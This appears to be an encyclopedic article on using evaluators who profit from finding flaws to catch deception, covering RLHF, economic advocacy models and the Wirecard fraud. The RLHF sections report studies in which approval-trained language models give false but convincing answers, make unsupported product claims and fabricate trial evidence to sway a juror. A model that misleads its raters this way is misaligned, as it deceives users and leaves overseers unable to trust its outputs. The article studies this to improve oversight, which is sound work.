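# Evaluators with opposed incentives as a check on deception

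## Human approval and reviewers who gain from finding flaws

An opposed evaluator is a person or system that gains by finding a flaw in someone else's work that others accept as real. A short seller makes money when a dishonest company's shares fall, a defence lawyer wins by discrediting the prosecution's evidence, and a security researcher collects a bounty for each software bug that a company confirms. Most reviewers are instead cooperative raters, who score a report or computer program on request and have no stake in finding fault with it. The argument for opposed evaluators is that people with something to gain look harder, and so catch deception that cooperative raters miss.

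The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because companies use human ratings to train their chatbots. If an answer that only looks right earns the same rating as one that is right, training won't favour the correct answer. One possible fix is to reward some evaluators for finding faults.

### How approval training works

Approval training means training a model to produce what human raters, or a model of their ratings, score highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent answers, have it write several answers to the same prompt, and ask people which they prefer. Because people are slow and expensive, the developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate these choices. The reward model gives every answer y a score r(y), and the gap between two scores predicts how often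 people prefer one answer to the other. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer y to y′ is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))), so raters split evenly between answers with equal scores and prefer an answer that is two points ahead about 88% of the time.

In the last step, the developers adjust the language model to raise its average reward, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how this step affects a bad habit the model already has, in their case sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealised form, the trained model gives each answer y with its old probability multiplied by e^(βr(y)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r(y) is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly the training optimizes for reward. A trait therefore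 becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr(y)) is higher among the original model's answers with the trait than among those without it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the original model gives a polished but wrong answer 10% of the time and a plain correct one 90% of the time, and the polished answer scores two points higher. The wrong answer rises to 45% of outputs when β is 1 and 86% when β is 2. No one asks for wrong answers, and the calculation doesn't depend on what the model intends.

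Shapira and colleagues argue that optimization of this kind only amplifies bias already present in the learned reward. When the reward comes from preferences, it reflects what raters like. A reward from a correct mechanical check, such as a proof checker, should not have this bias. The amplification also fades where the original model almost always gives the same answer, because there are few other answers to reweight. In their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour shifted accordingly in every configuration they tried.

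### Deception with or without intent

Deception here means any misleading output, whether or not it is intended, although the word usually implies intent. Researchers disagree about this usage. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They contrast a poker player's bluff with a stick insect's camouflage and with a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. Telling a bluff from a conditioned habit requires judging a model's beliefs and goals, and they think that questions about these may have no determinate answer for current models.

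*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception without requiring intent. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief inconsistent with the signaler's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the signaler. The paper still separates hallucination (content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source) from deception, arguing that the system gains nothing from hallucinating. Approval training blurs this distinction, because a made-up statistic that pleases a rater does earn reward. Catching the statistic is also much the same job for a reviewer whether it came from deception or hallucination.

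### The experiment of 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether approval training widens the gap between how often a model's outputs look correct and how often they are correct. They distinguished the true reward (whether the output is correct), the human reward (whether a person with limited time judges it correct) and the reward used in training, an automated imitation of the human one. They worried that a model optimized on the imitation would exploit weaknesses that real people share with it.

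Wen and colleagues used two tasks on which they could check correctness independently. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, about 34 on average. The starting models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for the time. For the passage questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of arguments on that task and the other to general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that their raters mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

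Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the outputs for 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, and they did not know which model had produced each output.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
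|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chat reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong. Subtracting it from 100% gives the detection rate, the share of real flaws that evaluators report, which fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30%, and from 70% to 52%. On the passage questions, raters ended up catching fewer flaws than the half they would have caught by flipping a coin.

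The raters kept up their effort after training. They used their full three minutes on the passages, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the output had changed. The original model had often fabricated evidence clumsily or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the fabrications were more convincing and the arguments were consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read, and they passed all of the raters' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, against 58% for the original model's program, and was still accepted. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate and misled people far less often.

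Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a passage and $1.50 for an incorrect one. On programs, they earned $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one. They were neutral examiners, meaning people whose pay does not depend on which verdict they reach, or depends only on whether it is accurate. Paying them for accuracy did not protect them from being misled.

### What later work has found

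In December 2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reported problems in the experiment's code. For the passage questions, the reward model did not receive the passage. The model being trained did, but the code cut the passage so short that in roughly 86 to 88% of cases it no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Neither model could therefore reliably tell which answers were correct, so training could reward little besides persuasive guessing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

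The re-run by Chandna and colleagues covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They raised doubts about the programming task, where the code truncated about a third of the prompts, but did not pursue them. Wen and his co-authors replied that the missing information was deliberate, since real raters cannot check long documents either, but their paper did not mention it. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in deployed products that companies tuned on user feedback. The 2024 result is probably best read as showing what training does when the approver cannot see the facts. That finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, but it is still a concern because such approvers are common.

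Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, simulated a shop in which the customer sees only prices and relies on an AI assistant for everything else. They compared small Llama models before and after approval training for immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the feature was present in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. After training, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction score. Probes of the model's internal probabilities suggested that it had not become confused about the products, but that its statements no longer reliably reflected its information. The exact percentages deserve little weight because another language model classified the statements and the shop is artificial,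 but the increase in unsupported or false claims is clear.

The most recent test, from October 2026, rewarded models for changing beliefs rather than for winning approval. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, and the models were rewarded only for moving another model, the juror, toward conviction. With a sceptical juror, training raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

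Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. The models identified some as false, which points to deception in the ordinary sense, but accepted others, even outside the courtroom conversation. As training went on, the fabrications became easier to spot, yet the models became worse at spotting them. Intent, or whatever stands in for it here, therefore seems a poor guide to which outputs need catching. Training the prosecutor to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on legitimate strategies with a penalty for illegitimate ones, which can be applied only if someone detects them.

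The evidence is mixed. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) includes a comparison of how often six public models, some trained by imitation and some on preferences, fake compliance with a request. The preference-trained models faked compliance slightly less often, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.44). Six models are too few to rule out a modest effect, and faking compliance is a different failure from winning over a rater. Still, the result counts against any claim that approval training makes models more deceptive across the board. The positive findings above come from models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters in settings where the audience could check little or nothing.

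### The proposal in a strong and a modest form

The strong form of the proposal is that human approval remains an adequate signal for training and judging AI systems, provided that some evaluators gain from finding flaws. Whenever an output misleads in a way that matters, one of these evaluators has to find the flaw and prove it to whoever decides, before the mistaken rating shapes the model. This also has to keep working once the model trains against the new arrangement, as the models in these experiments trained against the old one. The strong form fails if there is even one class of serious flaws that nobody can find or prove.

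The modest version of the claim is that replacing some cooperative raters with evaluators who gain from finding flaws uncovers more real flaws for the same money, without too many false accusations. This could be true for software but false for legal advice. The next section covers economists' formal argument for rival advocates. AI models that act as critics, and staged debates between models, are attempts to automate the same idea.

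The evidence so far is inconclusive for both forms. Wen and colleagues did not pay anyone specifically to find flaws, so their experiment shows that skilled people missed flaws under one pay scheme but did not test a scheme that rewards finding them.

### Pay, role, independence and expertise

Talk of "adversarial" review tends to run together four properties of an evaluator, and evidence for one then passes as evidence for another.

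Under opposed pay, an evaluator earns more when a flaw she reports is upheld. An opposing role comes from instructions. If a manager tells a colleague to attack a plan, she becomes an assigned opponent, who argues against the plan whatever she believes and earns the same salary if it survives. Independence depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator. An accountant whom a company hires to audit its own books is a client-paid checker and has a reason to keep the client content, however skilled he is. An analyst in a public laboratory may be fully independent and still gain nothing from finding a fault. Expertise is the ability to recognise a flaw when looking at it, and money does not immediately supply it. An amateur bounty hunter with a strong incentive to find flaws may submit only mistaken reports.

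These properties can occur separately in practice, which makes it hard to tell why a review succeeded. If a hired team of attackers finds holes in a product that the company's own staff had missed, the cause could be the fee, the instructions, the team's distance from the product's managers, or greater skill. A clean test would vary one of these and hold the others constant. Wen's raters had relevant skill, and the blinding removed one source of bias, but Wen did not test a change in their pay. A bonus for each real flaw, for example, would surely have raised the number of flaws they reported, but without a penalty for false reports, they would have had nothing to lose by raising false alarms.

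### What the judge adds

An invented example illustrates the problem of false alarms. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 hide a flaw and 950 are sound. Cooperative raters flag 10 of the flawed outputs (a 20% detection rate) and 19 of the sound ones (a 2% false-alarm rate). Opposed evaluators search harder and accuse more freely, flagging 40 of the flawed outputs (80%) and 190 of the sound ones (20%).

The opposed evaluators found four times as many flaws as the cooperative raters, but a smaller share of their accusations were true. Of their 230 accusations, 17% were true, compared with 34% of the cooperative raters' 29 flags. A judge has to decide which alleged flaws are real. The judge may be a court, a market, a company's triage team, a human rater or another model. An accusation that the judge accepts is called an upheld claim, and it may still be false.

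| Who has flagged or upheld | Flawed outputs | Sound outputs | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative raters, no judge | 10 | 19 | 34% |
| Opposed evaluators, no judge | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Opposed evaluators, judge upholds 90% of true and 10% of false claims | 36 | 19 | 65% |
| Opposed evaluators, judge upholds half of each | 20 | 95 | 17% |

With a discerning judge, reviewers who gain from finding flaws do better than cooperative raters. They catch 36 flaws instead of 10, and 19 sound outputs are condemned either way. With a judge who cannot tell true accusations from false ones, the share of true claims does not change, and 95 sound outputs are condemned along with 20 flawed ones. A developer who trained on those verdicts would punish good work almost five times as often as bad.

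The odds that an upheld claim is true are the product of three ratios: flawed to sound outputs, the evaluators' detection rate to their false-alarm rate, and the judge's rate of upholding true claims to the rate for false ones. Here that is 50/950 × 4 × 9, or about 1.9 to 1. The cooperative raters' ratio of detections to false alarms was 10, compared with 4 for the opposed evaluators, so a flag from a cooperative rater is better evidence than an accusation from an opposed evaluator. On these numbers, opposed pay produces more claims, but each is less likely to be true, so more depends on the judge's ability to reject false ones. If only 5 outputs in 1,000 hide a flaw, only about 15% of the claims upheld with the same evaluators and judge are true.

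The gain from an opposed evaluator therefore depends on the judge. In approval training, the obvious candidate is another human rater with only a few minutes, the kind of person the polished wrong answers fooled in the first place. Such a judge can check some criticisms more easily than others. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, an opposed evaluator who found an input on which the program fails could give it to the judge, who would only have to run the program. If the evaluator instead claimed that an argument quoted selectively, the judge would have to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes.

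## Why opposed interests can bring hidden facts out

An opposed evaluator who claims that an argument quotes selectively can prove it by showing the judge the omitted sentence. The judge then has to check only that sentence, not the whole passage. Economists call such material verifiable evidence, meaning that its owner can withhold it but cannot fake it, and the judge can check it. Since the early 1980s they have used mathematical models to study what a judge can learn from people who hold such evidence and want a particular verdict, and when it helps to set two of them against each other.

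### What a judge can learn from silence

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) introduced persuasion games, in which an interested party such as a salesman decides which facts to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less than others over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer has to wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

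Suppose that furnaces come in ten equally common grades, from 1 (worst) to 10, that every seller holds a certificate of the grade, and that buyers pay in proportion to the grade they expect. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would expect the average, 5.5, so sellers with grade 6 or better would gain by showing theirs. The remaining furnaces would then average 3, so sellers with grades 4 and 5 would show their certificates too. That would lower the average to 2, so sellers with grade 3 would show theirs, and then sellers with grade 2 would do the same. Buyers could then infer that any furnace offered without a certificate is grade 1.

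In this example the facts come out without a rival seller. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, concluded more generally that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. The furnace buyer has to know that certificates exist and that sellers prefer a high price, and work out what it means when a seller doesn't show one.

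The argument weakens when a party may honestly have nothing to show. For example, if 200 of 1,000 programs from different software companies have a serious flaw, and a random half of the companies have run a test that always finds it, the 400 companies with clean results will publish them. The other 600 will say nothing, and 200 of their programs are flawed, so a silent company's program has a one-in-three chance of a flaw. A judge who rejects all 600 programs rejects 400 sound ones, and a judge who accepts them all lets through 200 flawed ones.

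If a competitor independently finds and publishes half of the flaws, 100 come to light, and the share of flawed programs among those that nobody has spoken about falls from 33% to 20%. This helps even a naive judge, who accepts any program until someone shows evidence against it. Milgrom and Roberts found that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. Gentzkow and Kamenica, summarizing that result, explain that the truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party wants it known.

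That condition is easy to overlook when the parties are broadly rivals. Two dealers who both sell gas furnaces will expose the faults in each other's models, but neither has reason to mention that gas prices are about to rise. Milgrom and Roberts therefore concluded that competition is not generally enough when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

### Paying people to look

In the disclosure argument, the parties already have their evidence, but finding evidence usually takes work that someone has to pay for. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked whether one investigator or two opposed ones could find it more cheaply. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate that model and apply it to government budgets.

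A government can raise a ministry's budget, cut it or leave it alone. Evidence of unmet need alone leads to a rise, and evidence of waste alone leads to a cut. If investigators find both, the evidence cancels out and the budget stays where it is, just as if nobody had found anything. Investigators cannot forge or conceal what they find. Their pay can depend only on the decision, because effort and the quality of evidence are hard to write into an enforceable contract. Dewatripont and Tirole call the evidence "unverifiable" in this contractual sense, although the decision-maker sees it and can trust it.

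Suppose searching one side costs 1 and finds evidence with probability 0.3. A single investigator gets a prize w whenever the budget changes. If he searches both sides, the budget changes when exactly one search succeeds, so his chance of the prize is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If he searches only one side, it is 0.3. The second search raises his chance by 0.12, so he will do it only if w is at least 1/0.12 ≈ 8.33. At that prize, his expected payment is 3.5 for work that costs him 2.

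Now hire two advocates, one who wins a prize only if the budget rises and one who wins only if it falls. Each collects when her own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so each needs 1/0.21 = 4.76. Each expects to receive 1, exactly the cost of her search, and the government pays 2 in total. The difference grows as evidence becomes easier to find:

| Chance that a search succeeds | Prize for one investigator | His expected pay | Prize for each of two advocates | Their total expected pay |
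|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.50 | 2.25 | 11.11 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 8.33 | 3.50 | 4.76 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 12.50 | 6.00 | 4.17 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 22.22 | 11.00 | 4.04 | 2 |
| 0.5 or more | no prize works | – | 4.00 at 0.5 | 2 |

At a probability of 0.5, the second search is as likely to destroy the investigator's case as to make one, so no prize will persuade him to carry it out. At any probability, if he can see the result of the first search before starting the second, he will stop once he has evidence for one side, because he already has the prize and can only lose it by looking further.

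The single investigator stops looking because contrary evidence costs him money, even if he is honest and favours neither side. He could be paid for accuracy instead, but only if someone learns the truth in time to pay him. Wen and colleagues could pay their raters more for correct verdicts because they had an independent check on every answer, which the government in the budget example never gets.

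Real searches often take several rounds, and Beniers and colleagues show that this makes advocates more expensive. Once one advocate has found evidence, the other can at best bring the decision back to the status quo, so she gives up unless that outcome also pays. But paying for the status quo also rewards advocates who do nothing. Suppose there are two rounds, evidence for each side exists with probability 0.6, and a search finds existing evidence with probability 0.5. The first search succeeds 30% of the time, but after a failure the chance drops to 21%. By their formulas, each advocate must then be paid 4.67 if the status quo holds and 9.33 if she wins. She expects to earn 4.67 for searching that costs her 1.70 on average.

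They recommend having the advocates take turns. The first is paid as before. The second starts after the first has reported, and her prize depends on what the first found. If the first found evidence for a rise, the second earns 1/0.3 = 3.33 for evidence that restores the status quo. If the first found nothing, she earns the same for winning a cut. Neither advocate is overpaid. European governments often prepare budgets this way: spending ministries ask for money, then the finance ministry looks for cuts. Taking turns is slower or, if time is short, limits each side to one round of search. An opposed evaluator who examines a finished piece of work is in much the same position as the second advocate.

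Advocates who care about their cause may cost even less. Kim (2014) found in *Partisan Advocates* that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they argue opposite sides. He also extended the analysis to contracts that pay for the information itself, so the case for advocates does not depend entirely on contracts that tie pay to the decision.

The calculation assumes that the judge sets the prizes. In a lawsuit or a political campaign, the stakes come from outside, and a rival can discourage search. Suppose that winning is worth 4 to each side. An advocate with no opponent would search, since her expected gain of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 is more than the cost. Against a rival who is certain to search, her expected gain falls to 0.3 × 0.7 × 4 = 0.84, which is less than the cost, so she would not search. If both advocates follow the same strategy, each searches about 56%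 of the time. They average 1.11 searches between them, only slightly more than the one search an advocate would do alone.

### Advice that the judge cannot check

Sometimes experts cannot prove what they say. Suppose a council asks an engineer how much to spend on repairing a bridge, and the engineer would like the figure to be somewhat higher than the council would want if it knew the facts. If the council believed exact figures, he would overstate them, so it learns to discount what he says and gets only rough information. As Beniers and colleagues note, earlier work on such unverifiable advice found that communication improves as the interests of adviser and listener become closer, which seems to count against choosing advisers with strong interests.

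In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) asked whether a decision-maker benefits from consulting two experts in turn instead of one. They found that consulting both always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. One statement from each opposed expert does not reveal the full truth, but an extended debate in which they can rebut each other may.

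The first two results can be understood by asking when a statement goes against the speaker's interest. If two engineers prefer large budgets, the council learns very little when they agree on one. An engineer who prefers large budgets and an accountant who prefers small ones can each make concessions that the other never would. This stops working when each expert is extreme enough to say the same thing whatever the facts are. In the 1999 version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan concluded that a "cabinet of extremists" has no value.

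The advantage of opposite biases also depends on what the decision-maker can do with the advice. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, the principal (the person who needs the advice) can commit in advance to a way of using it, including an element of surprise. In that setting, a second expert can be useful even if he is as biased as the first or more so, and the principal prefers equal biases to opposite ones. Krishna and Morgan's result concerns a decision-maker who listens and then does what seems best at the time, so it doesn't prove that opposition is always the best arrangement.

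### Contending parties or a neutral investigator

Instead of hearing two sides, a judge can investigate, which lawyers call the inquisitorial procedure, as opposed to the adversarial one. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two in a case where an investigating judge is on average as well informed as the parties. The adversarial procedure was still strictly better, because the judge can allocate the burden of proof, which decides who loses when nobody proves anything.

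A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Either a company or its critic is right, with equal probability. The company has proof in 80% of the cases where it is right, and the critic has proof in 40% of the cases where he is right. Each side shows proof only when it helps. An investigator who finds the truth 60% of the time, the average of those two rates, and otherwise guesses is wrong in 20% of cases. An arbitrator who rules against the company whenever it offers no proof is wrong only when the company is right but has no proof, which is 10% of cases. If the critic must provide the proof instead, the error rate is 30%, because he loses whenever he is right but has no proof.

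The arbitrator gains from knowing which side is more likely to have proof. If both parties had proof 60% of the time, the arbitrator and the investigator in this simple version would each err 20% of the time. Raising the better-informed party's chance of having proof from 80% to 90% would cut the arbitrator's errors from 10% to 5%, while raising the critic's from 40% to 50% would change nothing. Shin's 1997 working paper describes the same pattern as increasing marginal returns to an interested party's information, which the arbitrator's own information does not have.

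This result supports relying on interested parties over a neutral investigator, but it gives little support for adding a critic. When the company bears the burden of proof, the arbitrator in the example never needs the critic's evidence. Paying evaluators only for the flaws they prove, while accepting everything else, puts that burden on the evaluators. If the developer of a system knows far more about it than outsiders do, the example suggests that the developer should have to show that the system is sound. This is often impossible, because no number of passed tests proves that a program is correct, even though one failing input proves that it is flawed.

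Real judges may be less shrewd than Shin's arbitrator. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that starts with a prejudice and treats the evidence as a random sample, even though each litigant has selected the evidence that favours its own side. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

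Selection on both sides can cancel out. Suppose that the jury has no prejudice, that a machine fails on 70% of days, and that the buyer and the maker each collect 100 days of records. The buyer shows the jury only the 70 failures he found, and the maker shows only the 30 good days she found. A jury that naively pools them sees 70 failures in 100 days, which is the correct rate. If the maker collects only 50 records, she has 15 good days to show, and the jury sees a failure rate of 82%. If she collects none, the rate is 100%. Froeb and Kobayashi concluded from the model that complaints about jury bias and crude reasoning may be overstated, but in this example the jury can still be far off when one side searches less.

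The same economists, Kobayashi and Froeb, were less favourable to the adversarial contest in a later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000). The paper assumes that an adversarial court works from the most favourable piece of evidence on each side, while an inquisitor averages a sample. The parties have better information and the inquisitor is neutral. Neither regime dominates, and much depends on how the evidence is spread. For example, if five estimates of a loss are 80, 95, 100, 105 and 120, the average and the midpoint of the extremes are both 100. If the 120 were 200 instead, the average would be 116 and the midpoint 140. Outliers therefore distort the adversarial result more, but it can be more accurate than the average when errors have firm limits.

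### What the results need in order to hold

Almost all of the reassuring results assume that nobody can fabricate evidence. In the budget example, an honest advocate breaks even, while one who forges proof against an honest rival collects 4.76 seven times in ten, or 3.33 on average, so forgery is profitable whenever it costs less than 3.33. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, drop the no-fabrication assumption and let parties misrepresent evidence at a cost. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can safely rely on two well-informed opponents when misreporting is prohibitively expensive. A language model, however, can invent a fact with almost no effort. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained fabricated more when they faced a sceptical juror, so scepticism can draw out false certificates as well as real ones.

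Opponents provide some protection against fabrication, since each gains by exposing the other's. Palumbo, in *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems*, extended the advocates model to evidence that agents can manipulate, and found that rival advocates monitor each other efficiently. She judged this better than fining agents for detected manipulation. Such monitoring still requires that at least one side can tell a forgery from the real thing and convince the judge.

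The opposing parties must also have comparable ability, or the judge must know how unequal their abilities are. Otherwise the naive jury sees too many failures, and the arbitrator puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. An evaluator with less information, computing power or time than the producer will not report flaws that a stronger evaluator would have proved, and a judge may take that silence to mean the work has no flaws.

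The more completely the parties' interests conflict, the less the judge has to notice. If they are truly opposed on the point in question, the judge may only need to read what both sides hand over. If they share an interest, as the two gas dealers do, the judge will learn about fuel prices only by asking why nobody has mentioned them. Laboratory subjects often fail to draw that kind of inference from silence.

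Collusion can undo the whole advantage of advocates. At the prize of 4.76, two advocates who both search break even. If they agree that only one will search and that they will share any prize, they expect to win 0.3 × 4.76 = 1.43, which leaves 0.43 to divide after the search cost of 1. The agreement is easy to keep because the advocate who sits out would gain nothing by secretly searching. To make two searches worthwhile, the government would have to raise the prize for each advocate to 8.33, the same prize the single investigator required, because two colluding advocates are in effect one investigator. At probabilities of 0.5 and above, again, no prize makes two searches worthwhile.

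The party being examined can also pay the evaluator directly to stay silent. If an upheld flaw would cost a company 10 and earn the evaluator 4.76, any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. She can do her part by withholding what she has found, without lying.

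## Short sellers and the Wirecard fraud

Short sellers are evaluators whose incentives oppose those of the companies they bet against, and nobody appoints them. Anyone who suspects that a listed company is lying about its accounts can bet that its shares will fall, and any winnings come from other investors. The company can't dismiss these critics, although it can sue them. Short sellers have been doing this long enough to leave a record of the frauds they caught and missed, and of how some of them cheated.

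### How a short sale pays

A short seller borrows shares, sells them at the current price, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. On 24 February 2016, shares in Wirecard, a German payments company, fell from 42 to 33 euros. Someone who had borrowed 1,000 shares and sold them for €42,000 could have bought them back for €33,000 and made €9,000, less the lender's fee. If the price had risen, she would have lost money, and her potential loss was unlimited because a share price can rise without limit.

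Everyone who trades the shares acts as the judge. When enough of them believe that a company is cheating, they sell, the price drops and the short seller profits. The truth of the accusation matters to her only if it affects the price before she buys the shares back. The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model win their prizes with evidence that nobody can forge, but a short seller can profit from a false accusation if other investors believe it.

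A short seller who discovers a fraud and keeps quiet has to wait for someone else to discover it before she can profit. Meanwhile, she pays the borrowing fee and has to put up more cash as collateral each time the price rises. Publishing her findings may make the price fall years sooner. Activist short sellers therefore short the stock first, then release a critical report and disclose that they stand to gain from it.

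### Twelve years of accusations against Wirecard

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants and took a small fee on each. In countries where it had no banking licence, many of them in Asia, it said that local partners handled the payments and that much of the money due to it sat in escrow accounts, which a trustee holds for both sides. Jakubeit (2021), in *The Wirecard scandal and the role of BaFin*, traces accusations against the company back to 2008, when representatives of a German association for small shareholders accused it of manipulating its balance sheet. It later emerged that these representatives had bet that its shares would fall. Wirecard answered with a special report from the accounting firm EY, which also became its auditor. The allegations persisted, and for more than a decade Wirecard's defenders replied that the critics were trying to push the share price down.

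In April 2015, Dan McCrum, a reporter at the *Financial Times*, began a series of blog posts called "The House of Wirecard", which questioned the company's accounts. He has said he first heard about Wirecard from John Hempton, an Australian fund manager who looks for dubious companies to sell short. Later that year McCrum examined Wirecard's purchase of Hermes, an Indian company with low turnover, for about €330 million.

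The report that caused the fall of February 2016 came from an unknown organisation called Zatarra Research & Investigations. It was anonymous and over 100 pages long. In it, Zatarra accused Wirecard of fraud, corruption and hiding revenue from illegal gambling. Zatarra also alleged that Wirecard overpaid for companies, some of which it bought from former employees or others with ties to the company, and set a target price of zero euros for the shares. Wirecard called the report wholly untrue.

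Accounts differ on who wrote the report. Jakubeit names only Fraser Perring, a British short seller whom German prosecutors identified as the publisher. Press accounts also name Matthew Earl, another British short seller, who has spoken publicly about his part in the work. The two men worked on it together, so it is probably wrong to credit Perring alone.

BaFin, the German financial regulator, investigated the people who had profited. An internal memo later quoted by the FT described the suspects as mainly Israeli and British citizens and raised the possibility of an insider ring. BaFin filed a criminal complaint in May 2016, and in December 2018 the Munich prosecutors concluded that the report and the fall in the share price amounted to market manipulation. In 2020, a few weeks before Wirecard collapsed, a court closed the case against Perring as less serious.

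Meanwhile, Wirecard's share price more than doubled in 2017 and peaked in August 2018, and the company joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading companies. EY gave Wirecard's accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning one without reservations, for every year from 2009 to 2018. A whistleblower approached Germany's accounting enforcement panel in 2016, but the panel does not seem to have examined the allegations.

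On 30 January 2019 the FT reported, on information from a whistleblower inside the company, that a Wirecard accountant in Singapore had used forged and backdated contracts to create suspicious payments. Within two days the shares fell from 167 to 108 euros, and a week later Singapore police raided the company's offices. BaFin asked the enforcement panel for a special audit but did not make the request public. On 18 February it announced a two-month ban on short selling Wirecard, the first it had placed on a single company's shares. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two FT journalists, including McCrum, and several short sellers.

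The FT went on to report that almost all of Wirecard's profits from Asia came from three partner companies, and it sent reporters to look for them. They found one in a largely unmanned office suite in Dubai and another sharing premises with a tour bus company in Manila. In October 2019 the paper published internal documents that pointed to a concerted effort to inflate sales. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, a competitor of EY, to do a forensic audit.

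In its report of 28 April 2020, KPMG said it could not verify that most of Wirecard's stated profits for 2016 to 2018 existed, because Wirecard had not supplied bank confirmations for the escrow accounts. EY then checked directly, for the first time, with the banks in the Philippines that supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. The money was not there, and the confirmations EY had received were forgeries. Wirecard announced the problem on 18 June, police arrested its chief executive, Markus Braun, on 22 June, and the company filed for insolvency three days later. Braun went on trial in Munich in 2022 and denied the charges.

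### Suspicion, documents and access

Short sellers noticed that the prices Wirecard paid for companies made no sense and that the companies' sellers had ties to Wirecard. They said so publicly four years before the collapse, but they could not show that a particular bank account was empty. Insiders supplied documents, which journalists checked and published. EY and, later, KPMG had the power to ask a bank for a balance, and Wirecard paid both firms.

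Short sellers, who stood to profit if the fraud was exposed, helped start the search but did not deliver the proof. KPMG, which Wirecard paid just as it paid EY, took less than a year to establish what EY had missed for a decade. This was probably because EY was performing a routine annual audit, while KPMG had specific accusations to test and impatient investors waiting for the result. KPMG would not have had those accusations without the FT's articles, and short sellers had contributed some of the early leads.

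Economic research on the burden of proof helps explain why the earlier accusations failed. In Shin's model, an arbitrator does best by ruling against the better-informed party when that party offers no evidence. KPMG in effect did this when it asked Wirecard to prove that the money existed and reported that Wirecard could not. BaFin instead put the burden on the critics, who had no access to the accounts, and asked what they stood to gain. Their motives were a fair subject for a regulator, since people who had bet on a fall in the share price were among the accusers in 2008 and 2016, but those motives were not evidence about whether a bank account existed.

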